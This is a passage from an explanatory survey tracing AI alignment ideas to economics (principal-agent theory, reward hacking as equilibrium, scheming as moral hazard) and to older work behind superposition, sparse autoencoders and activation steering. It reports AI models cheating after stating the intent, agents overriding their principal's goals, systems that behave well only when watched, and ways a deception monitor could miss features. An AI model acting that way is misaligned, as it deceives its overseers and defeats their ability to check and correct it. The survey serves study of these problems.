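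The multi-task result applies most directly to AI. Designers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for letting other drivers merge is hard. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may have to reward speed less than they could, so that a weak and unreliable signal about courtesy still has some effect on how the car drives.

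The theory of ownership is harder to apply. Economists sometimes advise a principal to sell the firm to the agent, who then keeps the profits and has a strong incentive to run it well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a system that tags photographs on a social network. Its designers could reward it for correct tags, network size and advertising revenue, and penalize it for bad publicity. Google's software had tagged Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all of these measures. But advertising revenue is a proxy too. Selling the whole firm would mean giving the system the designers' true objective, and if they could write that down, they would not have an outer alignment problem.

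### How norms complete a contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield focus on what happens outside the contract. In an example they take from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on the boxes. A person paid a fixed sum per box would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention vases either.

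An employee avoids breaking a vase even if her contract doesn't mention it, because the written terms are only part of her agreement. She knows that her employer might charge her for the vase or fire her, that other people would think her careless, and that she would probably feel ashamed. If she and her employer disagreed, a court could decide what the contract implied. Both sides can sign an incomplete contract because they expect the same customs and institutions to fill its gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need similar support from outside the reward function.

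They consider programming a list of norms into the robot as hopeless as writing a complete contract. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, nobody may care about the vase. If the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods, the answer changes again. The robot needs the ability to predict how a community would judge an action in its setting, and a reason to avoid actions the community would condemn. In people, guilt and shame provide much of that reason. A robot has neither, and a fine or a bad reputation would not affect its behaviour unless its designers built it to respond to them.

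Language models have changed part of this problem. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2025) notes that these models absorb many signals about norms from their training text. These norms are mostly Western and can go out of date. A model trained mainly on text written before the pandemic might treat remote work as unprofessional. Knowing a norm also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, a model stated in its reasoning that it intended to cheat, and then did.

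### The 2026 equilibrium model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turned the multi-task result into a general claim about trained AI systems. If an evaluation covers only some of the qualities people care about, they argue, the system will always put too little effort into the others. Let wᵢ be the value people place on quality i and rᵢ its weight in the score. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the share of the system's drive that comes from the score rather than from what people value. The system then behaves as if the weight of each quality were

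λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the score covers it

(1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not

Suppose a system writes reports, and people value clarity and accuracy equally, with a weight of 1 each. Each quality equals the square root of the effort the system puts into it, and the system has one unit of effort to divide. An even split gives the highest total value, √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.414. But the system's score counts only clarity, with a weight of 1.

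If half the system's drive comes from the score, its weights are 1 for clarity and 0.5 for accuracy. Because value grows with the square root of effort, the system divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, or 4 to 1. It puts 0.8 of its effort into clarity and 0.2 into accuracy, and the total value falls to 1.342, a loss of about 5%. If nine-tenths of its drive comes from the score, the weights are 1 and 0.1, the split is about 0.99 to 0.01, and the total value falls to about 1.09, a loss of about 23%.

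Wang and Huang call this outcome inevitable and base it on four assumptions that they think no alignment researcher would deny:

- The work has more than one quality.
- The evaluation has fewer dimensions than the work has qualities.
- The evaluation influences the system's behaviour.
- The system's effort is limited.

The proof also requires the system to behave as if it were maximizing the weighted sum, with λ above 0. If training had given the system exactly the designers' values, λ would be 0 and the distortion would disappear. Two other assumptions are that further effort on a quality brings diminishing returns and that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it. Wang and Huang accept that the neglect is smaller when work on one quality also improves another, as when careful reasoning makes a report both clearer and more accurate.

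The proof also assumes that the score depends on some qualities and not on the rest, which does not follow from the second assumption. Suppose the scorer gives each report one number, the sum of its clarity and its accuracy. The score has one dimension and the report has two, but a system that maximizes this score splits its effort evenly and loses nothing. Wang and Huang object that a single overall score can push the system in only one direction, but here that is the right direction. A system neglects accuracy because its scorer cannot judge it, however many numbers the scorer gives.

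The paper's method for predicting which qualities a system will overdo also fails in this example. It divides the system's weight for each scored quality by the value people place on that quality, and predicts too little effort when the ratio is below 1. If λ is one half and clarity has a weight of 0.5 in the score, the ratio for clarity is 0.75. But the system puts 0.69 of its effort into clarity, when the best amount is 0.5. This happens because the direction of the error depends on how the ratios compare, and the ratio for accuracy is even lower, at 0.5.

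Wang and Huang also argue that giving a system more tools makes the problem worse, because designers then have to check how the tools work together. Suppose that each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality worth checking, and that the designers can make five checks per tool. With 10 tools there are 55 qualities and 50 checks, which cover 91% of them. With 50 tools there are 1,275 qualities and 250 checks, which cover only 20%. This is a useful warning for developers of coding agents, though the calculation counts all the qualities equally, and many pairs of tools may hardly matter. Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would start deliberately making its work hard to evaluate.

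### How openly AI researchers borrowed

AI researchers have acknowledged outer alignment's debt to agency theory for more than a decade. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described two principal–agent problems, one between the sponsors of an AI project and the developers they employ, and another between the developers and the system they build. He thought ordinary management techniques could deal with the first, but that the second, which he called the control problem, would need new ones. LaCroix cites several later papers that draw the parallel openly, and says misspecified objectives correspond roughly to outer alignment. AI researchers therefore borrowed the idea knowingly and often extended it.

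Wang and Huang cite the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, Grossman and Hart, and Hart and Moore, but not Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who had applied the same multi-task result to AI eight years earlier. Wang and Huang's paper does add something to the economics. An employer cannot look inside an employee's head or hire the same person twice under different contracts, but AI developers can inspect a reward model, change one incentive and run the same system again. They could therefore test predictions that economists can rarely test cleanly.

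### Whether smarter agents are worse agents

It is harder to say whether the economists' findings, and not only their concepts, apply to advanced AI. In 2019 Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or fewer complaints to the police, until those goals no longer match what people want. He also feared that some systems would seek influence for its own sake and that people might eventually lose control of them.

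In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson objected that the large literature on agency does not support the fear that agency failures will lead to an AI catastrophe. Agents can earn *agency rents*, the extra gains they get because the principal cannot see everything they know and do. Hanson thought it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If AI systems doubled what people achieved, people would lose about twice as much to agency problems but would still be better off. Economists had found that agency problems are harder when outcomes are noisy, when agents can coordinate or when agents are difficult to replace. They had not found the same for smarter agents, although their models usually assume perfectly rational agents.

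Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable advisers. He therefore thought that people who consider AI a special case should have to argue for that view.

Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, responded with historical examples of child monarchs. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists study agents whom strong institutions will punish for serious betrayal, and that nobody can assume the same of future AI systems. His examples show that agency relationships can fail catastrophically, but not that a wider gap in ability makes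 this more likely. As a commenter pointed out, showing that would require comparing how often advisers depose children with how often they depose adults.

Hanson's evidence has a similar limitation. A model in which every agent is perfectly rational cannot show what happens as agents become smarter, because their intelligence never varies. Critics who consulted contract theorists in 2020 argued that the models fit Christiano's scenario poorly for other reasons too. Economists rarely study a principal who is less capable than the agent, and they usually assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, whereas in some of the best-known AI scenarios the disaster comes from an action nobody had thought of. The results also depend heavily on the details of each model.

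The critics also reported that Christiano did not expect unusually high rents. In his view, AI systems could earn ordinary rents, accumulate influence, and later use what they had gained to do damage. Agency theory measures what an agent extracts from a job, not what the agent does with it afterwards, so on this view the literature neither supports nor counts against his scenario. Hanson replied that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that economists could model this if it mattered. The critics thought new models could help estimate how much AI systems could extract.

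Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson reported in 2023 that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task, and that GPT-4 held more rigidly to its earlier training. The experiment shows the kind of conflict the theory describes, but little was at stake, and it doesn't settle whether the conflict grows with capability.

### Scheming as moral hazard and adverse selection

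Researchers have since applied the same economic vocabulary to *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers or users do not share. Safety researchers use "covert subversion" for a system that acts against people's wishes now and hides it, and "deferred subversion" for one that behaves well until it has gained enough trust or autonomy to act later. Rauba and colleagues argued in January 2026 that both labels are unnecessary, because economists already call the first moral hazard and the second adverse selection. They also pointed to *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested people will reveal information or act as the designer wishes.

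Moral hazard and adverse selection do identify what the supervisor cannot see, the system's actions in the first case and its real aims in the second. But the match is looser than Rauba and colleagues' conclusion suggests. Economists distinguish the two problems by whether they arise before or after the parties sign a contract. Rauba and colleagues admit that "contract" is ill-defined for an AI system and propose using its public release as the dividing point instead. The new labels also include details missing from the old ones. Someone who sells a bad car as a good one is a standard case of adverse selection, but the seller is not waiting for a chance to act against the buyer.

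Economists' remedies are harder to apply to AI than their terms are. The miner's bonus works because his employer knows that he wants money, but nobody knows what a scheming system wants. Another remedy is costly signalling, which the economist Michael Spence described in 1973. Employers can use education to identify able workers if studying is much harder for everyone else, even if it teaches nothing useful. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested an equivalent for AI. A misaligned system should lose more than an aligned one by letting people correct its decisions, so a system's willingness to ask for human input might reveal which kind it is. They also noted that a system could defeat this test by asking only about decisions on which it already agrees with people.

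## Distributed representation and sparse coding as superposition and sparse autoencoders

A scheming system could behave well whenever people are watching, so some researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for evidence of its aims in its activations. This would be easier if each unit of a network stood for one thing, but most units in language models do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team, at Anthropic, suspected that the cause was *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. They searched for the features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Neuroscientists,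 mathematicians and early neural network researchers had already worked on versions of both ideas.

### Many units for one concept

In the 1980s, researchers described *distributed representations*, in which a pattern of activity across many units represents a concept and each unit takes part in many patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits Geoffrey Hinton with showing in 1986 that networks can learn such representations.

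Hinton also developed *coarse coding*, in which each unit covers a broad range of cases and the overlaps between units provide the precision. For example, three touch sensors can distinguish five positions on a strip if sensor A covers positions 1 and 2, sensor B covers 2 to 4, and sensor C covers 4 and 5. A touch at position 1 sets off only A, a touch at 2 sets off A and B, and a touch at 3 sets off only B. But touches at 1 and 3 together also set off A and B, exactly like a single touch at 2. Coarse coding therefore works best when few things happen at once.

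In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe compared several codes for sixteen objects, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A *local code* has one unit for each object, such as a red triangle, so it needs sixteen units. A code with a unit for each shape and each colour needs eight. A *dense code* needs only four, because four units that are either on or off have sixteen possible patterns.

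The shorter codes can be ambiguous when two objects appear together. With eight units, a red triangle next to a blue square activates the same four units as a red square next to a blue triangle. With four units, the patterns for two objects can combine into the pattern for a third.

### Sparse coding, compressed sensing and entanglement

A code is *sparse* if most of its entries are zero for any given input. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that sparse coding of natural images could explain the behaviour of simple cells in the visual cortex, which respond to edges at particular positions and angles. Their method looks for a *dictionary*, a set of elements that can be added together to reproduce each image. Using xᵢ for an image, D for the dictionary and αᵢ for the list of amounts of each element, it minimizes

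Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Dαᵢ‖² + λ‖αᵢ‖₁ )

where ‖xᵢ − Dαᵢ‖² is the error in reproducing the image and ‖αᵢ‖₁ is the total size of the amounts, ignoring their signs. Raising λ makes the codes sparser and the reproduction less accurate. Counting the active elements would measure sparsity more directly, but their total size is much easier to minimize.

The usual procedure alternates between finding the best code for each image with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. The problem had three names before researchers applied it to language models. Neuroscientists call it sparse coding, computer scientists call it dictionary learning and mathematicians call it sparse frame design, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

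*Compressed sensing* is the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. If the list has N entries, of which at most K are not zero, the number of measurements needed is roughly proportional to

K log(N/K)

With 1,000 features and at most 10 active at once, K log(N/K) is about 46. Doubling the number of features to 2,000 raises it only to about 53. The number of measurements needed is a constant multiple of these figures, and that many are enough only if the measurements meet certain conditions, such as overlapping little with one another.

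Machine learning researchers also discussed *entanglement*, in which one part of a representation mixes several causes of variation in the data. In a network trained on photographs of faces, for example, the same unit might respond to both the lighting and the angle of the head. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made separating these causes a goal of representation learning, and a literature on *disentanglement* followed.

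### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to show superposition directly. Its input x is a list of artificial feature strengths, most of them zero. A matrix W compresses the list into fewer numbers, and the network then tries to reconstruct the original list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature.

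Suppose the network has to store three features in two dimensions, and b is zero. It can represent them as three vectors of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another. To read a feature back, the network measures how far the stored vector points in that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU removes the negative readings, which leaves 1, 0 and 0, the correct answer. If the first two features are both active, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the network reads both back at half strength. If all three are active, their vectors cancel and every reading is 0.

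Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others and always with strength 1, two or more are present in only 0.7% of inputs, and the triangle's average squared error is about 0.004. A network that stored two features perfectly and ignored the third would have an average error of 0.05. But if each feature is present half the time, the triangle has an error of 0.56 and ignoring the third feature gives an error of 0.5, so superposition no longer helps.

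The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained followed this pattern. When features were usually present, the networks kept only the most important ones, as principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, would. When features were sparse, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions. Networks without ReLU never did this because they could not remove the interference. In some runs, the features formed regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

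Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes might occur only in such small networks. They also noted that if each feature is present a fixed share of the time, adding features increases the number active at once. By a bound from compressed sensing, the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

### Whether superposition is a new name

The researcher Stephen Casper has accused mechanistic interpretability of reinventing older ideas, including by renaming entanglement as superposition. Others have asked whether superposition is also just a new name for distributed representation. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, a note from the Anthropic team, answers that the older term covers two competing ideas, which he calls composition and superposition.

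*Composition* means representing an object by combining independent features, as when "red" and "triangle" together stand for a red triangle. Olah argues that composition competes with superposition because a group of units has a limited number of patterns. Four on-off units have sixteen patterns, and four features that can occur in any combination need all of them. If only one thing ever occurs at a time, the same units can distinguish sixteen unrelated things. Thorpe's eight-unit code uses composition, and his four-unit code uses superposition. Researchers who call both codes "distributed" may expect one code to have the advantages of both.

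Sparse features fall between these extremes. If only a few can occur together, many combinations never arise, and the network can use the spare patterns to represent other features. Olah thought that researchers on neural coding might already have made the distinction, and he asked readers for references.

Another difference is that a layer can be entangled without superposition. Suppose that a layer has two units and two features, represented by the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both units respond to both features, but the vectors are at right angles, so measuring along them instead of along the units recovers both features perfectly. Three vectors at 120 degrees cannot be separated in this way, because a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. Disentanglement researchers usually look for as many factors as a representation has dimensions, as Bricken and colleagues point out,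 while under the superposition hypothesis there are more.

A unit can also respond to several features in a network without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with one unit that is either on or off, and four equally common features, each followed by a different next word. If the unit responds to one feature, the network predicts the next word with certainty when that feature is present and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit responds to two features, the network always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the unit that responds to two features. Partly because of this example, the team stopped trying to design language models without such units and looked for features after training instead.

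Superposition is therefore a narrower idea than either older term. Its name, however, is older than the Anthropic work. Elhage and colleagues traced the use of "superposition" for artificial networks to work on word meanings by Sanjeev Arora and others. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, credit Paul Smolensky with a formal definition in 1990. For Smolensky, a representation Ψ is superpositional if the representation of two things together is the sum of their separate representations:

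Ψ(p₁ and p₂) = Ψ(p₁) + Ψ(p₂)

Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with a vision network whose activations for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball are approximately the sum of its activations for each object alone. Smolensky's condition does not require more features than dimensions. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) satisfy it with two features in two dimensions. Assuming that the two uses of "superposition" mean the same thing because they share a name would be an example of the jingle fallacy.

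### Replacing a search with a single pass

If a network's activations are sums of a few feature directions, finding those directions is a dictionary learning problem. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that it is "mathematically identical" to the classic problem. Elhage and colleagues note that this application reverses the usual viewpoint in neuroscience. Neuroscientists often treat neurons' activity as a sparse code for something else, whereas interpretability researchers look for a sparse code that explains the activity of a network's units.

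Sparse coding has to search for the best code for every new input. A sparse autoencoder learns a single rule, the *encoder*, and applies it to all of them:

f(x) = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df(x) + b

Here x is a list of activations, E is the encoder's weight matrix, b and c are constants, and f(x) contains the feature strengths. The decoder D serves as the dictionary and turns these strengths back into approximate activations x̂. Training minimizes the error in x̂ plus a penalty on the size of f(x), as in sparse coding. After training, computing a code takes one matrix multiplication and one ReLU.

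This shortcut makes errors with the three vectors at 120 degrees, whatever weights the encoder uses. Suppose the encoder measures the first feature as w·x + c, where w is a list of weights and c is now a single number. It should return 1 when the first feature is active alone and also when the first and second are active together, so the second vector must contribute nothing to w·x. By the same reasoning, neither can the third. But the three vectors add up to zero, so the first must also contribute nothing. The encoder then returns 1 for every input, and reports the first feature even when only the second is present. A search would get every case with one or two active features right, because the correct code is the smallest non-negative one that reproduces the activations.

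O'Neill and Klindt (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Even where compressed sensing guarantees that some method can recover the features, an encoder made of one linear step and one nonlinear step cannot recover all of them. They call the shortfall the *amortisation gap*, because the encoder spreads, or amortises, the computation needed for the search over many inputs.

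O'Neill and Klindt also compared sparse coding with sparse autoencoders on artificial data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features per input. When neither the features nor the dictionary was known in advance, the codes from sparse coding matched the true ones more than 10% better than those from a sparse autoencoder. The data were simple, since every input had the same number of active features and the features were unrelated. O'Neill and Klindt tested only basic versions of the autoencoder.

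Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods and deliberately chose a weaker one, the autoencoder. It can learn from billions of activations, which they considered necessary for finding the rarer features. They also worried that a more powerful search might find features that the network could not use. Much like the encoder, a layer of the network applies one matrix multiplication and one ReLU to its input, so a feature that takes a long search to detect may not affect the next layer.

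O'Neill and Klindt think this precaution may be too conservative, since a language model's activations already result from many rounds of computation. They trained a more complex encoder on the language model GPT-2 and found its features about as easy to interpret as those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This addresses the concern about interpretability more fully than the concern about whether the model uses the features, because a feature may be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it.

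### Earlier sparse codes for language

Researchers had applied sparse coding to language for years before the Anthropic papers. Much of this work concerned *word vectors*, lists of numbers that represent words and are learned from the contexts in which the words appear. Klindt and colleagues trace the search for interpretable concepts in such vectors back to 1989.

In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues turned ordinary word vectors into sparse ones and tested both kinds on people. Participants saw several words that scored highly on one dimension, plus an intruder, and had to pick out the intruder. They were right 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones. In 2012 Brian Murphy and colleagues had used a similar method to raise the score from 46% to 92%.

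In 2016, Arora and colleagues proposed that the vector for a word with several meanings is a weighted sum of the vectors for those meanings. The vector for "bank" would then contain a money part and a river part, which sparse coding could separate. In 2017, Anant Subramanian and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to word vectors, and in 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

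Bricken and colleagues (2023) cite Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian and Yun. They also credit Lee Sharkey and colleagues with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches. Olshausen commented on the 2023 paper before publication. Elhage and colleagues discuss Olshausen's early work, state that superposition "isn't a novel idea", and thank two people, including Trenton Bricken, for pointing out relevant research they had originally missed.

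Barez and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning. Interpretability researchers therefore borrowed the method openly and extended it. Readers who start with a later summary may get a different impression, since Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) still find it worth explaining, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, that superposition in visual data is a founding observation of computational neuroscience "under a different name".

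### What larger autoencoders found

The early work mostly used word vectors or small models. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion lists of activations from a 512-unit layer of a one-layer language model. Their dictionaries contained between 512 and 131,072 features, some of them surprisingly specific. Three features responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. One responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and the third to strings that decode to ordinary text.

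The team also trained a second model from a different random start to test whether the features were accidents of training. They matched each feature in one model with the most similar feature in the other, and the median correlation was 0.72. For the units, the median was 0.46. This suggests that the features are more reproducible than the units, at least between two models with the same design and training data.

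Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and images, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to sarcasm, errors in code, deception and flattery. Changing the strength of a feature could change the model's behaviour. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token (a word or part of a word).

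A larger dictionary did not use its extra capacity efficiently. The team counted a feature as "dead" if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Size of dictionary | Dead features | Features still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

All three autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. This matters for safety because Elhage and colleagues hoped researchers could one day list every feature in a model and show that no deception features took part in certain computations. That argument needs a complete list, and Templeton and colleagues describe theirs as incomplete. They also warn against reading too much into a deception feature, since a model may represent lying without producing lies.

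### Features in random networks

When there are millions of features, researchers usually have a language model describe them. The model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes an explanation. A language model then receives the explanation and new passages with certain words marked, and judges whether the marked words activate the feature. If it judges accurately, the feature gets a high score.

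Heap and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on anything the model has learned. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, which removed what the models had learned about language. Yet for the larger models, the features that autoencoders found in the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. For comparison, they kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to roughly the level of chance.

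The likely explanation is that text is already sparse. Most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve enough of this structure for an autoencoder to find. Heap and colleagues showed with small artificial examples that this is plausible, but did not establish that it is the cause. In smaller models, the scores separated trained from random networks more clearly, as Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer model.

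The features still differed between random and trained networks. In random networks they tended to respond to one word or a few, in every layer. In trained networks they became less tied to particular words in later layers, as one would expect if the model was building up more abstract concepts. The result therefore shows that a high score does not distinguish a learned concept from a word detector, not that features from trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparison with random networks. Julius Adebayo and colleagues had proposed a similar check in 2018 for *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's answer.

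### Features that may not be the network's own

A sparse autoencoder can also reproduce activations perfectly with the wrong features. Suppose that a layer represents two concepts as (1, 0) and (0, 1). An autoencoder could instead learn the directions (½, ½), (½, −½) and (−½, ½). Adding the first two gives the first concept, and adding the first and third gives the second, but none of the learned directions matches a concept. A sparsity penalty would favour the true pair here, because it needs only one active feature per concept. That pressure is absent if the autoencoder may always use two features.

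Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that this problem affects the whole family of methods. When the dictionary has more entries than the network has features, many solutions can have almost no error, and some of them recover none of the true features.

Training can also stop at a poor solution. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a single entry responds to two concepts and a second entry is dead. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the error, so training may stop there. This helps explain dead features and why Bricken and colleagues got better results when they reset entries that had stopped responding.

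Another failure is *feature absorption*. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for dogs and another for poodles. The autoencoder could activate both for a poodle, but the sparsity penalty is smaller if the poodle entry also includes everything about being a dog. The dog entry then responds to every dog except poodles. If the same happened with deception, a monitor that watched the general feature would miss any kind of deception with its own entry.

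A simpler method sometimes does better than a sparse autoencoder. O'Neill and Klindt cite an experiment on vision networks in which k-means, a much older clustering method, scored higher on measures of interpretability. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list duplicated features and features that change from one training run to the next among the known problems. They consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

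By 2012, mathematicians had proved that dictionary learning recovers the true elements under certain strict conditions, and Tang and colleagues cite these results. An autoencoder trained on a language model isn't guaranteed to meet such conditions, since nobody knows the model's true features or how many there are. Tang and colleagues improved recovery by fixing some of the learned features to directions already known to represent a concept. But this requires knowing what to look for, and Elhage and colleagues had wanted a list of features partly to find dangers that nobody had thought of.

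## Vector arithmetic and concept vectors as activation steering

Researchers looking for a known concept in a model do not need a full list of the model's features. They can average the model's activations over text that shows the concept and over text that does not, and treat the difference as the concept's direction. In *activation steering*, they add this direction to the activations while the model runs, to change what it writes. Alignment researchers took up the method in 2023. By then, language researchers had been doing similar arithmetic on word vectors for ten years, and computer vision researchers had used it to add smiles to images of faces.

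### Words and faces

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that adding and subtracting word vectors could solve analogies. To find the word that relates to "woman" as "king" relates to "man", they calculated

king − man + woman

and looked for the word with the closest vector, which was "queen". The psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson had proposed in 1973 that people solve analogies in much the same way, by completing a parallelogram in a space of meanings.

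The scoring method made the results look better than they were. The usual rule excluded the three words in the question as possible answers. Tal Linzen showed in 2016 that, without this rule, the closest vector was usually one of those three words. He also tested what happened without the arithmetic. If the question is which word relates to "tree" as "cars" relates to "car", the word closest to "tree" may be "trees" anyway, so a method that ignores "car" and "cars" can still get the answer right. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount two other criticisms, that word vectors depended heavily on word frequency and that not every interesting pattern in them affected the systems that used them.

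Image generators, which turn a list of numbers called a *latent vector* into a picture, allowed a more direct test because researchers could look at the result. In 2015 Alec Radford and colleagues took the latent vector for a smiling woman, subtracted the one for a woman with a neutral expression, added the one for a neutral man, and got pictures of a smiling man. They averaged the vectors of three pictures for each term because single pictures gave unstable results. In the same year Anders Larsen and colleagues used labelled photographs of faces. They averaged the latent vectors of the faces that had an attribute, such as glasses, and subtracted the average for those that did not.

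In 2016 Tom White found that removing smiles with his first "smile vector", which was built from such averages, also made the faces more masculine, because smiling and gender were correlated in the photographs. He solved this by balancing the smiling and non-smiling groups by gender before averaging.

### From explaining networks to controlling them

Been Kim and colleagues applied the idea to the inner layers of image classifiers in 2018. To get a *concept activation vector* for stripes, they recorded a layer's activations for striped pictures and for random ones, and trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups. The vector is perpendicular to the boundary between them. They then asked whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra":

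S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the list of activations for a picture x, v is the concept vector, and h is the rest of the network, which turns the activations into a zebra score. If S is positive for 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, the concept scores 0.9. Any two groups of pictures produce some vector, so the team repeated the procedure with random groups and discarded concepts that did no better than the random groups. They wanted to explain the classifier's decisions and did not try to control them.

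Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues designed their *plug-and-play language model* (2019) to control generated text. It combined an ordinary language model with a small classifier that detected, for example, positive sentiment. Before each new word, they calculated how the activations would have to change to raise the classifier's score, and moved them a little in that direction. This meant running the model forwards and backwards repeatedly to produce a single passage.

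In 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues searched for fixed vectors instead. They kept a language model's weights unchanged and used gradient descent, the standard training procedure, to find a separate vector for each sentence they wanted the model to produce. With these vectors, which they called *latent steering vectors*, the model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly. They could also change a sentence's sentiment by adding the difference between the vectors for positive and negative sentences.

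### The recipe

The methods that became popular in 2023 replace the search with subtraction. In its simplest form, the recipe has four steps:

1. Run the model on two contrasting sets of inputs and record the activations h at one layer.
2. Average each set and subtract, which gives the steering vector v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻).
3. Choose a strength, α.
4. While the model writes, replace the activations at that layer with h + αv.

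Suppose that a layer has only two units, and that the aim is to make a model more cheerful. The researchers collect four texts:

| | About the weather | About work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | (3, 1) | (3, 5) | (3, 3) |
| Gloomy | (1, 0) | (1, 4) | (1, 2) |

The steering vector is (3, 3) − (1, 2) = (2, 1). If the model's activations for a new prompt are (1, 3), steering with α = 1 changes them to (3, 4). To measure cheerfulness, the researchers can multiply each activation by the matching entry in the vector and add the products. The new prompt scores 5 before steering and 10 afterwards, close to the cheerful average of 9. With α = 4 it would score 25, far higher than any of the texts, and the later layers might not process such activations sensibly.

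The choice of texts matters as much as the choice of images did for White's smiles. If all the cheerful texts were about the weather and all the gloomy ones about work, the vector would be (3, 1) − (1, 4) = (2, −3), and it would push the model towards the weather as well as cheerfulness.

Kim's method gives a different vector even with balanced texts. A classifier can separate the two groups perfectly using only the first number, which is always 3 for cheerful texts and 1 for gloomy ones. The second number varies so much with topic that it helps little, so the classifier's direction is (1, 0). But cheerful texts also score 1 higher on the second number than gloomy texts on the same topic. The difference between the averages includes this gap, so it better describes how the groups differ, although the classifier's direction is better for telling them apart.

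When a concept has no obvious opposite to subtract, *mean-centring* subtracts the average activations for a sample of training text. According to *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023), researchers had already applied steering to how "loving" a text is, to reciting the capitals of countries and to truthfulness.

### Three methods from 2023

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues made a steering vector from only one pair of prompts. To get GPT-2-XL to write about weddings, they subtracted its activations for a blank prompt from those for the word "weddings" and added the result to its activations for other prompts. At the most effective layer, more than 90% of the completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

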